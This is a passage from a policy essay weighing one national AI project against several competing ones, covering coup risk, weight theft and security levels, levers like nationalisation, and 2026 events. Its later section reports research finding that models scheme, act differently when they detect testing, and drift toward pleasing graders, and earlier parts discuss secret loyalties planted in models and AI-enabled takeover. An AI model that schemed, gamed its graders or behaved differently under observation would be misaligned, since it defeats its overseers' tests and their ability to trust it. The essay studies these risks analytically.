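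More projects also means more chief executives who might try this, so Scher's argument about drawing from an urn applies to coups as well. Suppose each of five leaders is as likely to attempt a takeover as the head of a single project would be. If the chances are small, five projects are safer only if rivalry cuts each attempt's chance of success by more than about four-fifths. That is a large reduction, though it may be realistic for secret loyalties, which fail if anyone competent finds them. Extra projects can also make a coup by the head of state harder, and they don't add potential plotters in that case because there is one head of state however many projects there are.

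### When several projects end in one

Rivals limit each other's power only while they stay fairly close in capability. One company could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to a note in the forum version of Forethought's post, Davidson tends to define this as controlling more than 99 per cent of economic output and being able to keep that control indefinitely.

The first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, and ChatGPT. A competitor only four months behind could therefore be outclassed. The leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals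 or sabotaging them.

Some trends favour the followers. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, the cost of training a frontier model was growing about 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling threefold a year. Less wealthy groups could often match a frontier model after a year or two. Four groups had trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty had done so since. Even so, Davidson and colleagues think the number of groups at the frontier is more likely to shrink than grow. A follower a year behind can hold down the leader's prices in ordinary times, but it might offer no protection against concentration of power if automated research turns a year's lead into an enormous gap in capability.

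A private monopolist may also answer to fewer people than a government does. A national project in a democracy is accountable, at least on paper, to a legislature, courts and voters. A chief executive answers to a board that may consist of friends and to investors who may care mostly about growth. Davidson and colleagues mention that an AI company with a monopoly could grow faster than the rest of the country until it controlled most of the country's resources and became the de facto government without breaking a law. They don't say how plausible they find this. The advantage of a private monopolist is that it starts without an army, whereas a national project belongs to a state that has one.

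Even five equal companies would leave power in very few hands. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This is a good reason not to treat several projects as a cure for concentrated power, but the difference between five and one still matters, because models from competing companies are less likely to share a hidden loyalty, and each company has a motive to look for one in the others' models.

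Centralising AI development increases the concentration of power most when the alternative is several companies of similar strength. If one company is about to pull far ahead of the others, a public project with real oversight might spread power more widely than leaving that company in the lead.

### What a thief can attack

Theft can undo any arrangement for controlling a powerful model, because the thief can ignore the owner's restrictions. A project's *attack surface* is everything a thief could break into, trick or bribe. Part of the total attack surface across projects grows with the number of projects, since each has its own login systems, security team and copies of its weights. Another part grows with the projects' combined size, because every extra employee, building and contractor is a possible way in.

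If three companies with 2,000 staff each merge into one project, a thief faces one security system instead of three but still has 6,000 people to bribe. If the government then expands the project to 15,000 people to beat China, the thief has more potential targets for bribery than before the merger.

Forethought expects a single project to have better security overall, because it would be richer than any one company and could use government protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, and might attract them earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore suspects that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to overcome strong defences.

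*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what such defences would involve. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts and lists 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, including attacks on outdated software, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. Some are cheap; for example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device costs $180. The report also defines five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop.

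| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Multi-factor authentication; basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
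| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation outside production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

A project has to guard against every kind of attack, because excellent software is no help against a bribed engineer. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping China. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez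 that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it wanted. This claim is second-hand and outsiders can't check it, but it is consistent with the views of RAND's more pessimistic experts.

Research ideas are even harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that an important technique may be simple enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Such techniques are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Separate companies already do some of this by hiding their methods from one another. A merger would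 bring their secrets together, and one spy could then learn what previously took several, unless the managers rebuilt the barriers inside the new project.

### Three chances to steal against one

A commenter on Forethought's forum post took up Scher's urn argument and supposed that hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single national project. With three companies, the hackers have to divide their resources and may want the weights less, so the commenter lowered their chance at each company to 33 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent.

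The commenter made these numbers up for illustration, but they are enough to calculate when the two arrangements are equally safe. With three companies, the chance p of theft at each must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.5, which gives about 21 per cent. For two companies it is 29 per cent, and for five it is 13 per cent. Each of three companies would have to be less than half as likely to lose its weights as the national project, which is hard to achieve if the national project also has better security.

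Uneven security raises the risk of theft further. If the chances of theft at the three companies are 10, 30 and 59 per cent, the average is still 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 74 per cent.

Like the urn calculation, this one assumes independence. The commenter justifies this by saying that the companies have different security measures, but the companies also rely on much of the same hardware and software. RAND explains that states invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used programs because they can use one flaw against many targets. People reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects a large share of internet traffic.

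If the outcome at every company depended on the same flaws, hackers would succeed at all three or at none, and the chance of a theft would be 33 per cent, well below the 50 per cent for the national project. The true figure probably lies between this case and the one where the companies' risks are fully independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that hackers find a way into all three companies at once, and the rest of each company's 33 per cent risk is independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 53 per cent. Once the shared risk exceeds about 22 per cent, three companies are safer than one national project. The security case for a merger therefore depends heavily on how similar the companies' weaknesses are, which cannot be determined from public data.

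Thefts also differ in how much harm they do, since a thief who robs the third-best company gets only the third-best model. The commenter accepted that equal capability among the companies was a bad assumption, but noted that people who want several projects to balance power also rely on it. If one company is far ahead, only the theft of its weights would do much harm, and it has no equal to keep it in check.

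### Whether a government could protect several projects

Forethought's preference for several projects depends partly on the US government being able and willing to provide or require strong security for all of them. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't do this, but say they are not experts. There would probably be two to five projects to protect.

Some costs do not multiply with the number of projects. RAND recommends developing specialised hardware that would let a model serve users without exposing its weights, and a design that worked for one company should work for the others. The amount of guarding and staff vetting needed depends more on total size than on the number of owners. Specialists who know how foreign intelligence agencies operate are scarcer, and five companies would compete for them. But the US government already supervises secret work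 at thousands of private contractors, so five more organisations should not overwhelm it. It is less clear whether its protection would be good enough, since RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

Serving customers is a bigger obstacle, because companies have to keep their models available online, while SL5 puts security well ahead of availability. Some of RAND's experts also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, though others thought this was neither feasible nor justified. A national project with no customers could accept such limits far more easily, but it would lose much of this advantage if it sold access widely, as it would need to do to avoid concentrating power.

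Compliance is also hard to check, as Forethought admits, and a company losing a race has a motive to cut corners. SL4 for two to five projects looks achievable if the government helps pay for it and inspects the results. SL5 is much more doubtful, because in 2024 RAND did not think even one project could reach it. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still thought the top two levels of protection for research ideas might need government help and could take years to put in place.

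### The Manhattan Project leaked

The Manhattan Project put all the American work on the bomb under one command with heavy security, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently gave the Soviets information about the same design, and David Greenglass, a machinist, handed over sketches of parts. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin already knew about the programme. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

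General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to limit each worker to the information their job required. At Los Alamos he let scientists talk more freely because it helped them solve problems, and one of those scientists was the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. The Americans had also relied on Britain to vet him. An international AI project would face both difficulties, since its researchers would want to share ideas and each country would have to trust the others' vetting.

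The secrecy did work against Germany. German physicists held by the British in August 1945 could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima. But the project did not keep its secrets from a determined and well-placed intelligence service, and Forethought expects roughly the same of a single AI project facing China.

The comparison is limited, because nobody can know whether three American bomb projects would have leaked more than one did. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use what the spies had sent, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs little more than enough computers to run the model. An AI leak on the scale of Los Alamos could therefore do damage much sooner.

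### Trading theft against power

Measures against theft can concentrate power. Cutting the number of people who can access the model weights from several hundred to a few dozen leaves fewer people to bribe, but also fewer who might notice a crime and report it. Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to cite security when they demand exclusive access, and recommend security that holds against senior executives as well as outsiders. This would make it harder both to steal models and to give them secret loyalties.

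If these were the only two dangers, centralisation would be worthwhile when better security prevented more harm than concentrated power added. With the commenter's figures, a merger lowers the chance of theft from 70 to 50 per cent. If one theft in ten leads to a catastrophe as bad as a permanent dictatorship, the merger lowers the chance of catastrophe from theft by 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than 2 points. If the companies share weaknesses as in the example above, the merger lowers the chance of theft only from 53 to 50 per cent, and the limit drops to 0.3 points.

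Someone who favours centralisation on these grounds has to believe that a government can protect one project much better than several, and that whoever obtained a stolen model could do enormous damage before anyone could respond. They must also believe either that the single project would stay accountable or that one company was about to dominate anyway. The case is stronger if the main worry is terrorists and criminals, whom a well-guarded national project could probably keep out, than if it is China, because a merger would give China more reason to attempt theft and might not stop it from succeeding.

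## What can change the structure, and how easily

Arguments for or against merging AI projects matter only if someone can bring about or prevent a merger. A few people in Washington and at the companies could do so, and everyone else has to persuade them. Even if an advocate persuades them to act, the result may not be the kind of project the advocate wanted, because people who want a careful, accountable national project and people who want a reckless one would ask Congress for much the same law.

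The table lists the main levers. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Lever | Who can use it | Main cost | Reversible? | Can outsiders steer the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | Congress and the president | Paying the owners; taking on the company's contracts | Slowly and only in part | While Congress debates the law, but hardly afterwards |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Court cases; unwilling suppliers | Quickly | Hardly at all |
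| Equity stakes | The president and the companies; Congress if it has to find the money | The share price, or nothing if companies donate | Yes, by selling | Before the deal, over voting rights |
| Company mergers | Company boards, unless antitrust authorities object | Lost competition | Rarely, once staff and models are mixed | A little, through merger review |
| Compute allocation | The president, Congress, chip and cloud companies | Slower work at the projects that lose out | Yes, but the losers have lost time | Somewhat, if the rules are public |
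| Treaty project | Several governments and, for a formal treaty, two-thirds of the US Senate | Years of negotiation; shared secrets | A country can leave, but keeps what it learned | More than elsewhere, during negotiation |
| Antitrust | Federal agencies, states and courts | Years of litigation | Yes, on appeal | By supplying complaints and evidence |
| Mandated access to models | Congress or a regulator | Lost profit; misuse and copying | Quickly | Yes, while officials write the rules |
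| Weight-sharing | Congress or a regulator | More places to steal from | No | Over who may buy |

### Levers that centralise

Nationalisation is the most direct way to change the structure, but a president probably can't do it alone. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fairly for what it takes. The government would take on the company's spending commitments as well. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

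Public ownership does not centralise AI projects if they stay separate, and a government could later hand them back, as the US government did in 1920 with the railways it had taken over in 1917. But officials who returned an AI company could keep a copy of the weights, and its owners would then no longer have sole control of those models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others, without changing who owns the companies. The Act could still centralise AI development indirectly, because the president can also use it to allocate scarce goods. An order sending most new AI chips to one project would leave the others short. The Act also gives companies some protection from antitrust law if they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, which would remove one obstacle to pooling their work.

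Governments can influence the supply of computing power by owning some of it. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent. President Wilson began building a hydroelectric dam and factories at Muscle Shoals during the First World War. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the factories and a lease on the dam, but Congress turned him down and later put the region's power under a public authority. A public owner of data centres could serve one project or many, so the effect on structure would depend on its rules for customers. Advocates would also need patience, since Congress did not create the authority until 1933.

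An equity stake brings less control than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes one special share for a company that Anthropic's founders own. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the government held 5 per cent of the remaining votes, it would have about 2.5 per cent of the total. A separate trust chooses most of the board. Kim mentions two proposals that separate money from control. Publicly held shares without votes would pay citizens part of the profits, while a "golden share" would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety. A golden share might greatly affect how a company behaves, even if it had no market value.

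Companies could also merge by choice. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival met those conditions. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Information, Altman recently described three possible futures to his staff. One is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would not change the number of projects. Another, which he called "Demis's plan" after the head of Google DeepMind, would bring the large laboratories into or under a single organisation that resembles the European physics centre CERN and supplies models to its member countries. In the third, which he reportedly included for completeness, one developer grows so rich from self-improving AI that it cuts everyone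 else off from computing power.

OpenAI's leaders intend to choose a position within the next year, so outsiders have a chance to influence at least one company's view of a merger. That alone is unlikely to achieve much, because Altman told staff that OpenAI must not give ground to its rivals, and a company with that view is likely to favour a merger only on its own terms.

### Levers that keep development spread out

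Antitrust law works much better before a merger than after one. Regulators can ask a court to stop a purchase while the companies are still separate. Breaking up a monopoly takes far longer. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. American law also does not forbid a company from becoming a monopoly simply by making a better product. Antitrust law could stop the leading AI company from buying its closest rival, but might do nothing if the company outcompeted that rival with better products.

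Forethought proposes two measures for that case. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models close to its best through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model without holding its weights. It would also have to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips.

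By a rough calculation, a tenfold gap in effective computing power would put the buyers nearly 14 months behind. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, spending grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective computing power grows about 7.5-fold a year, not counting cheaper chips. The Chinese projects are already less than 14 months behind without any such rule. If automated research delivered three years of progress in four months, nine times the old pace, the same gap would put the buyers only about six and a half weeks behind.

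So the rule would burden the leader little today and would matter mainly if one project began to pull far ahead of the others, which makes it easier to pass now than later. Once it mattered, it would also be hard to enforce, since the leader would have to hand over powerful models every few weeks to companies with weaker security. Officials could end an access rule in a day if it went wrong, but nobody could get back weights that a competitor had already copied.

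### Is a single project inevitable?

Forethought denies that centralisation is inevitable, but accepts that if it were, trying to prevent it would be a waste of effort and advocates should start designing the best possible single project now. People who expect centralisation usually point to economies of scale, a decisive strategic advantage for the leader, or the government's interest in national security.

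The economic argument is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its training. One project might be cheaper overall, since it avoids duplicate work, but markets don't always reach the cheapest arrangement, and competition may produce better ideas. Forethought concludes that rising costs suggest there will be fewer projects, but not necessarily only one.

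No company has AGI revenue yet, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough version of the test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how much of the company's computing bill goes to training, research and internal use. The ratios below are calculated from its figures and are upper limits, because the estimated cost is a minimum.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
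|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue divided by that cost | 0.97 | 2.75 |
| The same, after the cost of serving customers | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| The same, after partner fees and marketing too | 0.02 | 1.8 |

Anthropic passes the test on total revenue but falls slightly short on what remains after the costs of serving customers and selling to them. But the threshold of two is meant for a project that has the whole market. Anthropic already shares its market with OpenAI, Google and others, so its revenue already reflects the split that the test is meant to allow for, and a ratio above one is enough. If three similar projects each had a ratio of 1.8, their combined revenue could pay for the training of five. Even if the extra competition cut total revenue by 30 per cent,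 it could pay for three.

This is too generous in one respect, because a project has to pay for more than computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its revenue covered about 97 per cent of its running costs. If the other projects do as well as Anthropic, the market can support roughly the present number of projects on this broader measure, and no more.

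Anthropic's computing costs also appear to be growing faster than its revenue, which makes the trend worse than the table suggests. Financial Express reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion higher than a year before, a rise of 329 per cent. That implies costs of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. On that estimate, revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.73 in the third. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost $103 billion a year once fully delivered, about one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If growth stalls, some projects will probably close or be sold.

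Still, the 2025 column shows why the test shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Anthropic failed it completely that year but kept training frontier models because investors expected revenue to arrive. A project can survive for years on such expectations. Economies of scale could plausibly reduce the number of US projects from five to two or three, but current accounts don't support the claim that they will reduce it to one.

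The argument that automating AI research will give one project a decisive strategic advantage is stronger. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A company's hopes are poor evidence that the plan will work, particularly in a document for investors, but they do suggest that projects won't hold back from trying.

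Forethought replies that outside oversight of the leader, cheap access and weight-sharing could make such an advantage very unlikely if a government implemented them well, but this doesn't show that a government will. All three need to be in place before the leader pulls away, since a company with that much power could resist or lobby against them. The reply establishes that this route to a single project is avoidable, but it doesn't give a reason to worry less about it.

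On national security, Forethought replies that a government can be heavily involved without a merger, for example through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. Events since 2024 mostly support this.

### The record since 2024

In its November 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI its leading recommendation. It proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with top priority for supplies under the Defense Production Act. These measures would have sped up several projects without merging them, which shows that a call to change the structure can become prominent without a plan for doing so. An advisory body can easily recommend a national AGI project, but Congress has not founded one.

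The Defense Production Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military supply chain instead of invoking the Act. A few officials made this threat within days and without a vote in Congress, so coercing a project is very easy for those who have the power to do it. Outsiders had little chance to influence how the officials used that power, and the aim was to loosen a company's restrictions, which is the opposite of what most safety advocates would want from government control.

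Inc. Russia reports that the government also placed export restrictions on Anthropic in June over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company closed access to the model for a time. At Thanksgiving, Mowshowitz mentioned in passing in *AI #196* that President Trump had intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chip company Nvidia after a fall in the stock market. If a president can decide who runs the most important supplier of AI chips, he may feel little need to nationalise it. Such informal power also bypasses the public debate in which an advocate could ask for safeguards.

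Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AGI might be better as a government project, but this doesn't commit him to anything, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A public listing would set a clear price for nationalising a company. It would also give pension funds and many ordinary savers a reason to oppose any attempt to pay less.

Proposals for partial public ownership of AI companies developed quickly in the summer. In early June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has his own bill, wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. Trump argued that the public should share in the gains, and Hale (2026) quotes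 him on this in the headline *'It would make 'em rich'*. By July Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company give the government a 5 per cent stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Small government stakes in AI companies are among the easier structural changes to bring about. A Republican president, a socialist senator and the head of a target company have all supported them at the same time, which is rare in AI policy. They appeal to such different people partly because they change so little: a 5 per cent holding in each of several companies would leave the number of companies and their management as they were. It would also mean that the government could lose money whenever it ordered one of them to stop. An advocate who wants public control would have to get voting rights or a veto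 into the deal, and the companies have most reason to resist those terms.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the new Congress

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among its members. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, runs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that could challenge an AI merger. These people would be well placed to restructure the industry if they wanted to.

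After the first meeting, on 16 October, Clayton described a study of risks and committees on reporting and response, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). None of this work concerns who owns the AI companies or how many there are. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force telling AI companies to report incidents. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton compared the government to a "cop on the beat". He said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that he wanted to avoid holding developers back.

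In December the Force met the companies again to discuss the voluntary White House accord they had signed in September. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reported that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. Someone campaigning for mandatory incident reports can therefore join a discussion officials are already having, while someone campaigning for a national project would first have to persuade them to discuss it. The final report could still surprise people, because the Force's remit includes standards for advanced models, and only one or two companies might be able to meet a strict enough standard.

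A body created by presidential announcement can disappear if the president loses interest. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

Congress changed hands in November. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, the Democrats will have at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. Novak expects investigations to begin once the new members take their seats in January. A majority can call hearings and demand documents, but it can't pass a law that Trump opposes, because overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to reach him.

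The election therefore makes it easier to expose or obstruct a bad merger than to create a good one. It also makes secret or informal arrangements with the White House riskier for a company, because its executives might have to explain them under oath. Advocates of mandated access or weight-sharing have gained allies who can help draft a bill, but until 2029 they will probably need either Trump's signature or an unusually large bipartisan majority to enact it.

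### The arguments over nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman has made the most forceful recent call for public ownership. The subtitle of *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He attacks Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model once it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he takes as permission for any smaller number. Some readers thought he was proposing to bail out struggling companies. He answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that he wanted the American left to aim for expropriation, and that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare".

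A government that took over an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts would have to honour, renegotiate or break them. Honouring them would look much like a bailout for the suppliers.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every big technological revolution, especially in communications, produces demands for sweeping political control. He says people always justify these demands by claiming the technology is too powerful to leave alone, whether their stated worry is safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth, and that AI is only the latest case. This is a useful reminder that people have often exaggerated the need for central control. But it is a weak argument about AI in particular, because it would apply equally well to a technology that really was too dangerous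 for private companies. Governments keep nuclear weapons out of private hands, for example, and few people think they should stop.

Ackerman and Thierer disagree about whether private owners or officials are the greater danger, but neither position implies a particular number of projects. Public ownership of several separate laboratories could meet Ackerman's aim, and Thierer's objection applies almost as much to a regulator directing five companies as to a state monopoly. The harder problem for Ackerman is that he objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state. Unless the law created some other owner, nationalisation would give that state the models and put them under the officials who wanted Anthropic's limits on surveillance removed. Supporters of public ownership therefore have good reason to settle who would control the models before calling for nationalisation.

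### How America decided to build one bomb project

Advocates of a national AI project cite the Manhattan Project more than any other example, and it is a good test of whether the people who call for such a project can steer it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government first responded by forming a committee with a few thousand dollars for research. For two years small groups worked in several universities.

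American work sped up after a British report concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible. In October of that year Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, to press ahead, and limited policy decisions to himself and five others. The army took over in 1942 and put General Groves in charge. Most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was. Within three years the project had spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, many of them through companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors.

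The decision to centralise work on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project was made quickly and needed very few people to agree. The project's supporters lost influence over it almost as quickly. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the original reason for the project had gone. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, but the work continued. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

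Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Scientists did have influence before and after the secret Manhattan Project. They helped persuade Roosevelt to begin it, and after the war, when Congress openly debated who should control atomic energy, they campaigned successfully for a civilian commission instead of continued military control. During the project, they had almost no say over how the government used their work. This suggests that AI safety advocates should get safeguards written into a public law at the start and be wary of a project that an executive order could create in secret.

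The arrangement also lasted well beyond the war that justified it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on nuclear fuel. Private companies could own reactors only after Congress changed the law in 1954, and could own the fuel only from 1964.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and the comparison does fail for centralisation in several ways. Roosevelt had no bomb industry to buy out, whereas a president today would face companies with shareholders, customers and lawyers. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion in 1945, which is over $30 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's spending commitments alone are more than twenty times that. Groves could also keep his scientists because the country was at war and no rival employer was doing the same work. AI researchers who disliked a national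 project could resign, and some would find work abroad.

The Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal. Everyone could tell that the bomb worked when it exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, so there was a point at which someone could ask whether to stop. AGI has no agreed test, so a national project could always claim that it was nearly there and needed more money, or that the next system would finally put the country out of China's reach.

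## What can improve the conduct of projects, and what it has achieved

Efforts to improve how AI projects are run aim to provide safer methods, critics who can see what is going on, and checkpoints at which somebody has to ask whether to continue. Projects need these checkpoints because they have no agreed end point. Researchers can develop safer techniques, managers can adopt rules, outsiders can inspect the work, and legislators can make any of this compulsory. These approaches fail in different ways, and they differ in how much of each would remain if a government merged the companies into a single state-run project.

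### Technical work that a project can adopt

Research on alignment, security and secret loyalties can reach a project in a few steps. Someone finds a method and shows that it works on large models, and the project's managers adopt it because it requires few resources or because they are worried. The method then has to keep working as the models improve.

Companies already do some of this work with outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a testing group's joint research with OpenAI on *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The researchers stress-tested training OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, and showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen. They also found that a model can increasingly favour what its grader prefers over what the user asked for as training by trial and reward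 continues.

These findings make other safety evidence harder to trust. If a model can recognise a test, passing the test is only weak evidence that it is safe. A company that keeps training the model until it passes may only have taught it to recognise tests better.

Efforts to improve projects' conduct are most likely to fail at adoption. A company can reject a new safeguard that would delay it by a month, and outsiders may never find out. Tests for secret loyalties in AI models have a worse problem, because the executive with the most reason to plant such a loyalty may also decide whether to run them.

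Of all the work on how AI projects are run, technical results would best survive a merger, because a training method or a secure chip design works the same way whoever owns the computers. New research is less certain to continue, because outside researchers need access to frontier models and a classified project could deny it.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

A *safety framework* is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A framework changes behaviour only if the tests detect the ability, the result passes a threshold the company set in advance, and managers follow the rule when it blocks a release. The company can also rewrite the rule before it blocks anything.

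In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3.0. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

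The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades. The last column, existential safety, covers a company's preparations for keeping very capable systems under control.

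| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
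| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic and xAI work in the same country and face the same rivals, but their scores are two whole grades apart. Conduct can therefore vary widely within one structure, which is part of what Hadshar and Davidson claim. Even the highest score is low, however, and of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved and four got worse.

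A careful company that publishes little will score badly on the index, and a change of half a grade may mean only that the panel judged more strictly. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI and wants the grades to put pressure on companies. Public grading does seem to draw out some information, since five companies answered the survey for the first time in the winter edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

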